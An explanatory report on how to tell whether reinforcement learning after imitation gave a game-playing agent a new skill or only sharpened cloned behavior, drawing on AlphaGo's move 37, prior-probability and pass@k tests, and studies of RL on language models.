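# Tests of whether reinforcement learning taught a game agent a new skill or sharpened what it had imitated

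## Two explanations for the gain from reinforcement learning after imitation

Many programs that play games learn in two stages. A neural network first learns to predict what human players did in recorded games. The same network then plays games, and a training algorithm adjusts it according to the results. The second stage usually makes the program stronger. This may be because the program learned to do something it had not learned from imitation, or because it now does reliably what it previously did only some of the time. The win rate does not show which of these happened, and researchers have developed several tests to try to find out.

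Both stages train a policy, which assigns a probability π(*a*|*s*) to each action *a* available in a situation *s*. To play, the program draws an action according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one. Behavior cloning trains a network, called the cloned policy, to predict the action a recorded player took in each situation. Reinforcement learning (RL) then changes the cloned policy in response to a reward, which in most board games is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting policy is called the RL policy.

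### AlphaGo's pipeline

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used both stages. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a supervised network (the cloned policy, in this report's terms) on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go server. For each training position, the algorithm adjusted the network's weights to raise log π(*a*|*s*) for the human's move *a*. The network predicted the human move in 57.0 percent of positions held back from training.

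The RL network had the same layout and started from the supervised network's weights. It played full games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which is a form of self-play. At the end of each game, the algorithm changed the weights in proportion to

Σ*ₜ* *z* · ∂log π(*aₜ*|*sₜ*)/∂(weights), with *z* = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The reinforcement learning update makes every move of a won game a little more probable and every move of a lost game a little less probable, whether or not the move was good. Over many games, the moves that help to win become more probable. Silver and colleagues ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.28 million games, in one day. The resulting network won more than 80 percent of its games against the supervised network.

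AlphaGo also used a value network and a tree search. The value network learned to estimate the winner from a position, using 30 million positions that each came from a separate self-play game. The tree search used the networks to choose moves during play. For each move it kept an average evaluation *Q*, a visit count *N* and the probability *P* that the supervised network gave the move. Each simulation followed the moves with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), until it reached a new position. It scored that position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game, then used the score to update *Q* for each move it had followed. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

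Measuring what RL did to a policy requires comparing the supervised and RL networks without search, as in the 80 percent figure, because a program with search can rate well over a thousand points higher than its policy network alone. On Silver and colleagues' Elo scale, where a gap of 230 points corresponds to winning 79 percent of games, the supervised network choosing moves alone rated 1517, while the full program on one machine, using the same policy network, rated 2890. The supervised network was weaker than the RL network on its own but worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves while RL concentrates on the single best one. One would expect this result if RL had narrowed the policy, though a narrower policy may still contain something new.

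### Why a cloned policy plays below its potential

Behavior cloning trains an agent to predict human moves, including mistakes. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes the goal of *human-like* play as reproducing the moves a player of a given strength would choose, errors included. The move a clone rates as most likely is usually sound, however. *Otter* (2026) reports that its model of human chess moves favors sensible moves even where the human blundered, because any particular blunder is rare in the data. The clone blunders when it samples from the less likely moves. If it gives losing blunders a total probability of 2 percent at each of its 40 moves in a game, it will blunder at least once in 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 percent, of its games.

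The recorded moves also come from many players of different strength, a case that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Transcendence*. If *k* players have move distributions *f*₁ … *fₖ* and each is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect clone learns their average, (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, so under ordinary sampling it can never beat the best of them. Always taking the most probable move can remove this limit. It works like a majority vote, because the players' mistakes are spread over different moves while their good choices fall on the same one.

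Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess networks that had learned only from games by players below a rating ceiling. Lowering the sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards moves that are already likely, raised the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 to a rating of about 1500 without changing their weights. This clearly demonstrates that a clone can be capable of much better play than it ordinarily shows. But the network with a ceiling of 1500 did not play above the level of its training data.

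Clones of strong players tend to play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, looked at Maia, a family of chess networks that each imitate players in one rating band. The weakest versions seem to outplay the people they imitate when run at low temperature, but the version for players rated 1900–1999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them. Go networks trained on master games have also reached only a middling expert level. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports the same shortfall in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. When Jacob and colleagues added tree search to their chess and Go clones, some settings won more than 90 percent of games against the clone alone and also predicted human moves better. This suggests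 that strong players plan, and that a network that outputs a move in one pass reproduces the planning only in part.

Shifting probability can repair scattered errors, but it probably can't fully make up for missing lookahead. If RL does make up for it, the agent must have learned a new skill.

### Sharpening and new skill

Sharpening means raising the probability of good behavior that the cloned policy already produced at a practical rate. A new skill is reliable behavior that the cloned policy did not produce within a stated, realistic number of attempts. These are working definitions. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes how researchers on language models also disagree over this distinction.

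Some authors use "sharpening" more narrowly. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses it for tilting a model towards the responses it scores as most certain, for instance those with the highest log π(*y*|*x*) for a response *y* to a prompt *x*, with no outside reward. Sampling chess moves at low temperature comes close to this. The wider sense also covers RL that uses wins and losses to turn a good move from the third most likely into the most likely, provided the clone already played it occasionally.

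AlphaGo's update rule makes sharpening a plausible explanation, but it does not confine RL to what the clone did. The rule acts on moves that the policy played, so behavior that never comes up gets no direct credit. Setlur and Kumar, writing about language models, describe a "rich-gets-richer" effect: when the model samples a success, training makes that success more probable, so the model samples it again. However, all positions share one set of weights, so a change learned in one position alters move probabilities in others, and the changed policy reaches positions that the clone seldom saw. Setlur and Kumar argue that RL goes beyond sharpening when it chains skills the model already has into long sequences that the original model was very unlikely to produce.

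RL can create skill in games. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by self-play without any human games, so it had no cloned policy to sharpen. It passed the original AlphaGo after 36 hours, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). However, its training included tree search at every move, which gave it a stronger training signal than wins and losses alone. The open question is whether RL created skill in any given training run that began from a clone.

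### Why strict possibility cannot draw the line

A cloned policy can normally produce any legal behavior, so a new behavior can't be defined as one the cloned policy could not have produced. A policy network normally ends in a softmax, which turns a score *zᵢ* for each legal action into the probability exp(*zᵢ*)/Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*). The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every legal action, and every legal sequence of actions, has some probability. With unlimited attempts, the network will succeed at anything the rules allow it to reach.

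The same holds for an untrained network. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a player who picks at random will produce any given series of 40 legal moves about once in 10⁶² tries. By the strict standard, that player can already play a perfect game, so no training could count as teaching it a new skill. The standard has the opposite problem if the program always plays its most probable move, because only one move is then possible in each position and any change in that move counts as a new skill.

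Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, address the problem for language models answering questions by considering how often a model succeeds instead of whether success is possible. They call a question accessible to a model if the probability *s* of a correct answer in one attempt exceeds a chosen threshold ε. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, so a behavior with *s* = 0.001 has a 10 percent chance of appearing within 100 attempts, 63 percent within 1,000 and more than 99.99 percent within 10,000. They calculate that even after 8,192 attempts without a success, *s* could be as high as 0.00037 (about one in 2,700) at 95 percent confidence.

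Any claim that a skill is new therefore needs to specify how many games are sampled from the imitation network, because that number can change the result. Suppose AlphaGo's supervised network would carry out a plan once in 10,000 games. A sample of 1,000 games would have less than a one in ten chance of including it. At the same rate, the plan would appear about 128 times in the 1.28 million games of the RL stage, often enough for the update rule to work on. The plan would count as new in a test of 1,000 games but not in one as large as the training run. A claim also needs a threshold for how often the skill must appear after training to count as reliable, since a rise from one in 10,000 games to one in 1,000 is tenfold but would hardly show in play.

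The unit of behavior matters just as much. It can be one move, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a sequence of moves, or a strategy that many different sequences would carry out. If a clone gives 5 percent to each of ten moves in a row, it already plays each move some of the time, but it will play all ten about once in ten trillion tries. An RL policy that plays the sequence regularly has only been sharpened if the unit is a single move, but its behavior is new if the unit is the whole sequence. A strategy lies in between, because its probability is the sum over all the sequences that carry it out, and that sum can be large even when the probability of each one is tiny. There is no natural point on this scale where sharpening stops. Reporting the rates before and after RL, for a stated unit, is more informative than labeling the behavior "sharpened" or "new".

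### The same win rate from either cause

Two hypothetical agents show how little we can learn from the win rate. Each starts from its own cloned policy and plays a fixed opponent, with half its games starting in open positions and half in closed ones.

| | Open positions, before and after RL | Closed positions, before and after RL | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% → 70% | 40% → 70% | 40% → 70% |
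| Agent B | 80% → 80% | no wins in 10,000 games → 60% | 40% → 70% |

Agent A's clone had a fair chance of winning from every start. Ten attempts from any start would have brought at least one win with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, which is over 99 percent. RL only had to make the wins more frequent, and small changes could do that. For example, cutting the 2 percent blunder rate of the earlier example to 0.5 percent raises the share of blunder-free games from 45 to 82 percent. Agent B's clone never won from a closed position, but its RL policy wins there more often than not. By the definitions above, with a budget of 10,000 games, only B has a new skill. The reported overall result would be identical for both agents. The 80 percent score of AlphaGo's RL network against its supervised network is also an overall result, and by itself it fits either explanation.

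### Why the answer matters

How much a test before RL can reveal about the model after RL depends on which explanation is right. If RL mostly sharpens what the model imitated, a developer who samples the cloned policy often enough will see, at low rates, most of what the finished model will do. If RL adds skills, a behavior can appear after RL even when a careful test of the cloned policy didn't find it.

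The evidence so far suggests that the gain from RL is partly predictable. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained language models to play chess and found that several measurements taken before RL, including test performance and hallucination rate, predicted performance after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) cautions that a high ordinary score before RL can be misleading, and proposes success over many attempts as a better guide. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that signals of how close a model already is to solving a problem account for less than half of the predictable change from RL. Checkpoints from other RL runs predicted the gains better, but they are of little help for making a prediction before the first run.

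## The probability the cloned policy gave to the new behavior

If RL only made a good move more frequent, the cloned policy must already have given that move a workable probability. A researcher can check this directly from the network's output, in four steps:

1. Freeze the cloned policy with the weights it had when RL began.
2. Let the RL policy play, and save each situation *s* with the action *a* that it chose.
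3. Run the frozen clone on each saved situation. Record the prior probability π(*a*|*s*) and the rank of *a* among the legal actions, where rank 1 is the clone's favorite.
4. Sample actions from the clone itself and record the same two numbers, to learn how often ordinary clone play includes choices this improbable.

A low-ranked move in one position can have a higher probability than a high-ranked move in another. When a chess player has one obvious recapture, the clone's second-ranked move may have a probability of 0.001, while in a quiet opening its tenth-ranked move may have 0.03. Probability matters most if the program samples its moves, and rank if it always plays the most probable one.

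The probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so their logarithms are easier to work with. The surprise of an action is −ln π(*a*|*s*), measured in nats. An action to which the clone gave probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 nats. The surprise of a series of actions is the sum of their individual surprises, because their probabilities multiply.

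| Choice | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A move the clone plays three times in five | 0.6 | 0.5 nats |
| A move the clone plays one time in ten | 0.1 | 2.3 nats |
| One of 325 empty points on a Go board, picked at random | 0.003 | 5.8 nats |
| A one-in-10,000 move | 0.0001 | 9.2 nats |
| Twenty moves in a row at 0.6 each | 0.00004 | 10.2 nats |

### Move 37

The best-known number of this kind is for move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Strong players rarely play one so far from the edge, and commentators first thought it was a mistake. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), AlphaGo calculated that only one in 10,000 human players would have chosen it.

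The figure comes from a post that Google published at the end of the match, which gave the move a one-in-10,000 chance of being played by a human, "based on our data". The post does not name the network that produced the number, but it was probably AlphaGo's supervised network, which predicts human moves and supplied the search's prior *P*. The RL network's output would not estimate what a human would do. A small, fast policy that AlphaGo used for playouts also learned from human games, but Silver and colleagues report that it matched the human move only 24.2 percent of the time, less than half as often as the supervised network. The figure is therefore almost certainly a prior probability from a cloned policy, as the test requires.

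The probability estimates how often the players in the training games would make this move in this position. The KGS players whose games trained the published network were mostly amateurs, and 35.4 percent of the games had a handicap. If the match version used similar data, the probability is weak evidence of how often a top professional would make the move. It is also an average over players, so 1 in 10,000 could mean that every player would make the move once in 10,000 times, or that one player in a hundred would make it once in a hundred times and the rest never would.

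Even so, by this estimate, training on human games had made the move far less likely than it would be by chance. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often.

It is also somewhat unclear whether Google reported the network's raw probability or the prior used in the search, which can differ. In the program that beat Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues applied a softmax temperature of 0.67 to the network's output. Under the usual definition, this raises every probability to the power 1/0.67, about 1.5, and rescales the results to sum to one. In a position where the network gives roughly 0.5 to one move and 0.1 to each of five others, a raw probability of one in 10,000 would become a search prior of about one in 500,000. If one in 10,000 was already the search prior, the raw probability was about one in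 750. Reports of a prior should therefore include the temperature.

### How search can play a move with a tiny prior

Written out in full, AlphaGo's search rule explores the action that maximizes

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ*_b* *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

Here *Q* is the average evaluation, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and *N* is the visit count. The sum covers all moves *b* in the position, and *c* sets how strongly the search explores. Silver and colleagues used *c* = 5 against Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits a move and grows slowly as it visits the others.

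A small prior can greatly delay a move's first visit. Suppose the favorite has a prior of 0.5, an average evaluation of 0.1 (a 55 percent chance of winning), and all the visits so far. An unvisited move starts with *Q* = 0. The search first tries it after five simulations if its prior is 0.1, and after about 50,000 if its prior is 0.0001. With a prior of one in 500,000, it would take about 100 million simulations, so the doubt about temperature matters in practice.

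AlphaGo could easily run 50,000 simulations. Its playouts ran at about 1,000 per second on each processor thread, and the distributed version had 1,202 processors. Once the search has tried the rare move, the number of further simulations it gets depends mainly on its value. If the simulations through it average 0.3, equal to a 65 percent chance of winning, nearly all further simulations go to it. AlphaGo plays the most-visited move, so the rare move must still get more visits than the favorite, which already has 50,000. The match version therefore extended the search whenever the most-visited move and the highest-valued move were different.

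The cloned policy's prior affects how soon the search tries a move, but has less influence on the final choice the longer the search runs. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, asks whether the search could have missed move 37. Under the search's selection rule, an unvisited move's bonus grows without limit, so a long enough search tries every legal move, but a search that runs out of time may not.

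### How much credit RL deserves for move 37

Bailey argues that move 37 needed a very high value to overcome its low prior, and that this value must have come from self-play. The fast playout policy learned only from human games, so the value network must have given the move its high value.

This is plausible but not conclusive. A playout policy can score a move it has never seen, because it plays both sides to the end of the game and the program counts the result. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with search and playouts but no value network, it rated 2416, although every trained part of that version had learned from human games. The clone alone rated 1517 and the full single-machine program 2890, so search with imitation-trained parts accounted for about two thirds of the difference. Move 37 may still have depended on the value network, since an average over many games can't show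 what produced one move. The record of the search could settle this, because AlphaGo kept separate totals for value-network scores and playout results on every move.

The RL-trained policy deserves even less credit. In the program that beat Fan Hui, the RL network chose no moves and supplied no priors during play. It generated the self-play games from which the value network learned, and Silver and colleagues found that these games produced a better value network than the supervised policy's games would have. DeepMind changed this step too for the version that played Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* explains that this version's value network learned from fast games played by AlphaGo itself instead of by the policy network alone, and that DeepMind repeated the procedure several times.

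In a documentary quoted by IT Brew, David Silver said of move 37 that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide". That fairly describes the whole program, but it does not show that RL had taught a policy to play the move. A test would be to run the RL network on the position without search and compare its probability for move 37 with the clone's. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.5, for instance, would be strong evidence that RL had changed what the policy itself plays, while a value still near 0.0001 would suggest that the move came from search and evaluation.

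### Lee Sedol's move 78

Two games later, Lee Sedol played a wedge between AlphaGo's stones at move 78 and went on to win. Google gave this move the same one-in-10,000 chance. A low prior means only that a choice is rare in the recorded games. Humans also make such choices, as Lee did here, so a low prior is not by itself a sign of machine invention.

The low prior may have helped Lee. In the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude relays an interview in which DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, put the chance of the wedge at less than one in 10,000. Uberdude infers that AlphaGo had explored few lines containing the move before Lee played it, as would be expected from the search rule.

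A low prior does not show that a move is good either. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 did not work, although it had prompted a fatal mistake by AlphaGo. Analysis with KataGo, a later and stronger Go engine, supports his view. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (AI Sensei, 2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) found that KataGo would also have played move 37, after making one exchange first. AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee's move 78 had the same reported prior, but only move 37 seems to be sound.

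Many rare moves are pointless. A player who is far ahead can waste a turn inside their own territory, and a clone of strong players will give most such moves a tiny probability. The test therefore needs a measure of a move's quality as well as its probability under the clone, such as a strong engine's estimate of how much the move gains or loses compared with the clone's most probable move.

### How well AlphaGo Zero predicted human moves

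A high prior is just as easy to misread, because an RL policy that mostly plays the clone's top-ranked moves did not necessarily get them from imitation. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet it often chose the same moves as professionals. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues measured how often the network's favorite move was the one a professional had played. The network from a three-day run matched the professional in 49.0 percent of positions, and a larger one from a forty-day run matched in 51.3 percent. A supervised network with the same layout as the three-day network, trained on the KGS games, matched in 54.3 percent.

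AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, yet it agreed with professionals in about half of all positions. That agreement must come from the game itself, because often only a few moves are good and any strong player will find them. An RL policy that started from a clone could likewise have relearned some of the moves it shares with the clone from winning and losing.

The gap of three to five points also doesn't reflect the difference in strength. With search, the three-day AlphaGo Zero overtook the player built on the supervised network within 24 hours. The forty-day version reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Without search, the forty-day version's network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. Of the two AlphaGo Zero networks, the one with more training agreed with professionals slightly more often.

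Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Average agreement with human moves cannot confirm or refute this, because the differences might lie in a few decisive positions or in small choices throughout the game. The prior-probability test would also need the supervised network's ranking of AlphaGo Zero's moves, but the figures give AlphaGo Zero's ranking of human moves.

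### From single moves to sequences

Suppose an RL policy carries out a plan of twenty moves, each of which had a probability of 0.6 under the clone. The clone would play all twenty with probability 0.6²⁰, or about once in 27,000 tries. The whole plan is therefore less likely under the clone than move 37 was, even though each move in it was the most likely one under the clone.

The plan's probability means little unless it is compared with the probabilities of other sequences of the same length. Suppose the clone gives each move in the plan a probability of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over four other moves. Its own sampled moves then have an average surprise of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 2.30 = 1.23 nats, or about 24.5 nats over twenty moves. The plan has a total surprise of only 10.2 nats and is the clone's most probable twenty-move sequence, despite its low probability. A better measure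 is therefore where the plan's total surprise falls among the totals of many sequences sampled from the clone.

But a total can also hide a very unlikely move. Replacing one of the twenty moves with a one-in-10,000 move raises the total to 18.9 nats, still well below the clone's average. So it makes sense to report the largest single surprise in a sequence as well as the total.

The calculation should include only the agent's own choices, given the replies the opponent actually made. If the opponent had replied differently, the same plan would have involved different moves, with a different probability. The probability of one sequence is therefore a lower bound on how often the clone would carry out the plan in some form, and the bound may be very loose.

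Silver and colleagues tracked joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, through AlphaGo Zero's training. They recorded when five joseki common among professionals first appeared in its self-play and how often it played them later. AlphaGo Zero eventually chose variations that professionals had not known over the familiar ones. But ten hours into training, its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move. If there had been a cloned policy to compare it with, that sequence would probably have looked as novel as the later discoveries.

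### Measuring very small probabilities

Very small predicted probabilities are hard to check. A network is calibrated if the moves to which it gives a probability of one in 10,000 occur once in 10,000 chances. Testing this with a million cases of such moves would yield about 100 expected occurrences, which would still leave an error of about 20 percent either way. Silver and colleagues held back a million KGS positions for testing, and most Go positions have many unlikely moves, so a check that pools these moves is feasible. However, most of them will be moves that nobody would consider. The network could be accurate on average and still be wrong by a factor of ten about early fifth-line shoulder hits, which are too rare to check separately.

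The same network can also give one move different probabilities depending on how the board is rotated or reflected, which changes the input but not the game. Silver and colleagues found that averaging the output over all eight orientations raised one network's accuracy from 55.9 to 57.0 percent, so the eight outputs must have differed. AlphaGo's search used a single random orientation for each evaluation. For a rare move, a researcher would do better to average the probabilities from all eight and report their spread.

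When different actions amount to the same behavior, the test should add their probabilities. On an empty Go board, for instance, the four corners are equivalent. If a clone gives probability 0.2 to the same opening point in each corner, and RL produces a policy that always starts in the upper right, the recorded surprise is 1.6 nats although nothing of interest has changed. Adding the four probabilities gives 0.8, which lowers the surprise to 0.2 nats. Silver and colleagues made this correction when they counted joseki, treating rotated and reflected versions as one sequence. The correction is harder when the actions are only roughly equivalent, as when a player can make two exchanges in either order but one order gives the opponent an extra option.

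The clone's probabilities are harder to interpret when the RL policy reaches situations that the clone almost never would. The clone has seen few similar examples, so its probabilities there may be close to meaningless. They may also be high even when RL has taught the agent something new. For example, suppose RL teaches an agent to steer the game into an unusual kind of position where the right moves are obvious. The clone will give each of those moves a high probability, and the new skill will show up only in the earlier choices that led to the position.

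One remedy is to collect two sets of decisions, one from the RL policy's own games and one from positions that the clone reached. AlphaGo's training already included most of the procedure for the second set. To generate varied data for the value network, the supervised network (the clone) played up to a randomly chosen point, one random move was inserted, and the RL network finished the game. Without the random move, the RL network would make its first decision in a position that the clone had reached by itself.

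A clone can play moves below a threshold of one in 10,000 by chance. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so those with a probability below 0.0001 can together hold up to 2.5 percent of the total. A clone that samples its moves could therefore average up to about two of them in a game where each side makes 75 moves. The total will often be smaller, which is why the procedure above includes a sample of the clone's own choices. If 0.5 percent of the clone's moves and 3 percent of the RL policy's moves fall below the threshold, the difference of 2.5 percentage points needs explaining. A single rare move, picked out after the game because it looked remarkable, is much weaker evidence. People looked up the probabilities of moves 37 and 78 because those moves had already attracted attention, in a match that contained hundreds of others.

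### Finding the decisions that matter

A list of surprising decisions does not show which of them made the agent stronger. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this for a language model that solves mathematics problems. The base model, trained to predict text but not yet trained with RL, takes the place of the clone. Its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). On 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, RL raised the model's success rate in one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

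A program then ran both models on the same partial answer. It sampled the next token from the base model unless the two models had different most probable tokens, in which case it used the RL model's. Only about 4 percent of the tokens came from the RL model, yet the program solved 18.4 percent of the problems, which recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from RL.

Much of this came from the first word. The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied widely. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its success rate to 13.2 percent. A surprising choice can therefore affect success even when it seems trivial, as this word does.

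The later choices contributed more. To test whether the base model merely needed to stop sampling at difficult points, Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening and the same rule but inserted the base model's own most probable token at each disagreement. The success rate was 14.7 percent, 1.5 points higher than with the opening alone, while the RL model's choices added 5.2 points. RL had changed which token was most probable at these points, and that change accounted for most of the later benefit.

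The paper's subtitle for these disagreements, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", is stronger than its criterion supports. A token counts as a disagreement if the RL model ranked it first and the base model did not, so the count can include a token that the base model ranked second and would sample with a probability of 0.4. The disagreements are also few only as a share of each answer. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4 percent is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. If the base model had given each of them a probability of 0.4, it would make all 250 choices about once in 10⁹⁹ answers. Each choice could therefore be ordinary sharpening, even though the exact combination would practically never occur without RL.

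The same experiment would work for a game agent that started from a clone. The clone plays, the RL policy's move replaces the clone's wherever their favorites differ, and the researcher calculates

(win rate of the mixture − win rate of the clone) / (win rate of the RL policy − win rate of the clone).

Replacing only the moves to which the clone gave a probability below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.0001, would show how much of the gain depends on moves it hardly ever played. If these replacements recover most of the gain, sharpening of single moves explains it poorly. If they recover almost none of it, the rare moves may still be new, but they are not why the agent wins more.

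## Success in many attempts compared with success in one

An agent can often reach the same goal by many sequences of actions, so the prior probability of any one sequence is a poor predictor of how often the clone succeeds. A more direct test is to have the clone attempt the task many times and count its successes. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. It comes from research on models that write code, where a program either passes its tests or fails them.

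### Estimating pass@k

For a policy with a success rate of *s*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, but in practice nobody knows *s*. A single run of *k* attempts gives a yes or no that may change on the next run, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard estimator that removes this bias. The researcher makes *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counts the *c* successes, and calculates

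pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them miss both successes. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent, where the simple formula with *s* = 0.2 would give 67 percent. The researcher then averages the estimates over all the tasks in the test.

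Pass@k with a large *k* detects behavior that is far too rare to matter in ordinary play. An agent that succeeds in 0.1 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If all 1,024 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

The estimator is also least reliable at the largest *k*. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate for each task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky success can change a task's estimate from 0 to 1.

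### Reading the two curves

The test plots pass@k against *k* for the clone and for the RL policy. The two hypothetical agents from the discussion of win rates show what to look for. Agent A went from winning 40 percent of its games to 70 percent from every start. Agent B kept winning 80 percent from open positions, and went from no wins to 60 percent from closed ones. If each start counts as a separate task, the curves look like this:

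| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, clone | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| Agent A, after RL | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Agent B, clone | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B, after RL | 70% | 96% | 100% |

Agent A's curves meet, which suggests sharpening. Agent B's stay apart, which suggests a new skill.

The curves can also cross. Suppose RL produces a policy that plays every start the same way each time, always winning from 70 percent of the starts and never from the rest. Its pass@k is 70 percent for every *k*. A clone that wins 30 percent of the time from every start scores 30 percent at *k* = 1 but 76 percent at *k* = 4. A crossing like this means that RL has made the policy's play less varied and left it unable to solve some tasks that the clone could occasionally solve.

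These readings depend on the range of *k*, because any gap would eventually close if both policies had some chance of success on every task. Published budgets range from 16 attempts, for language models that play chess, to 1,024 or more. If the curves meet near 100 percent, the tasks may have been too easy to separate the policies. Because the curves are averages, five newly solved tasks and five newly lost ones cancel out, so both are worth counting.

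### The dispute over language models

Yue and colleagues made this test popular by applying it to language models trained with RL on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The base model again takes the place of the clone. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

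| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL more than quadrupled success in one attempt on the training problems, while the share solved in 256 attempts slowly fell. RL also raised success in one attempt and lowered it in many attempts on code generation and on problems with pictures, and it did so for several families of models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL of this kind makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

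With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a correct number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of those, at least one solution used correct reasoning. The researchers also raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the RL model still fell behind at large *k*, so overly concentrated final probabilities explain at most part of the loss.

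The evidence that RL added little at *k* = 256 attempts is stronger than the evidence that it lowered success. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three matched or slightly beat the base model on the test problems at 256 attempts. The clear decline came with longer training. An additional check of how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model used only two problems.

In their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached an "AlphaGo moment", and gave move 37 as an example of a strategy that RL discovered by itself. They suggested that RL can do this in Go because it starts from scratch, whereas a language model starts from a pretrained policy that both guides and limits its exploration. AlphaGo Zero did start from scratch, but the version of AlphaGo that played move 37 started from a policy cloned from human players. In this respect, a cloned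 game agent is closer to language models than to AlphaGo Zero, although it has far fewer possible actions than a language model.

### The leash, and attempts to lengthen it

RL cannot reward a correct answer that the model never samples. Wu and colleagues, who proposed the threshold for accessible questions, call this limit an "invisible leash". Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this works in GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and weights its update for each answer by

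(*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant).

If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. It would have to learn from problems like this to go beyond the base model.

How much the starting model limits RL depends on how many attempts are sampled during training. With a success rate of 0.1 percent and groups of eight, about one group in 125 contains a correct answer, so a long run may produce several correct answers where a short one may produce none. Progress on easier problems can also raise the success rate on harder ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. This is the main reason to expect more from prolonged RL, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the set of solvable problems.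 Longer training alone is probably not enough, since the share of problems solved in 256 attempts was still falling after 450 steps in the run above.

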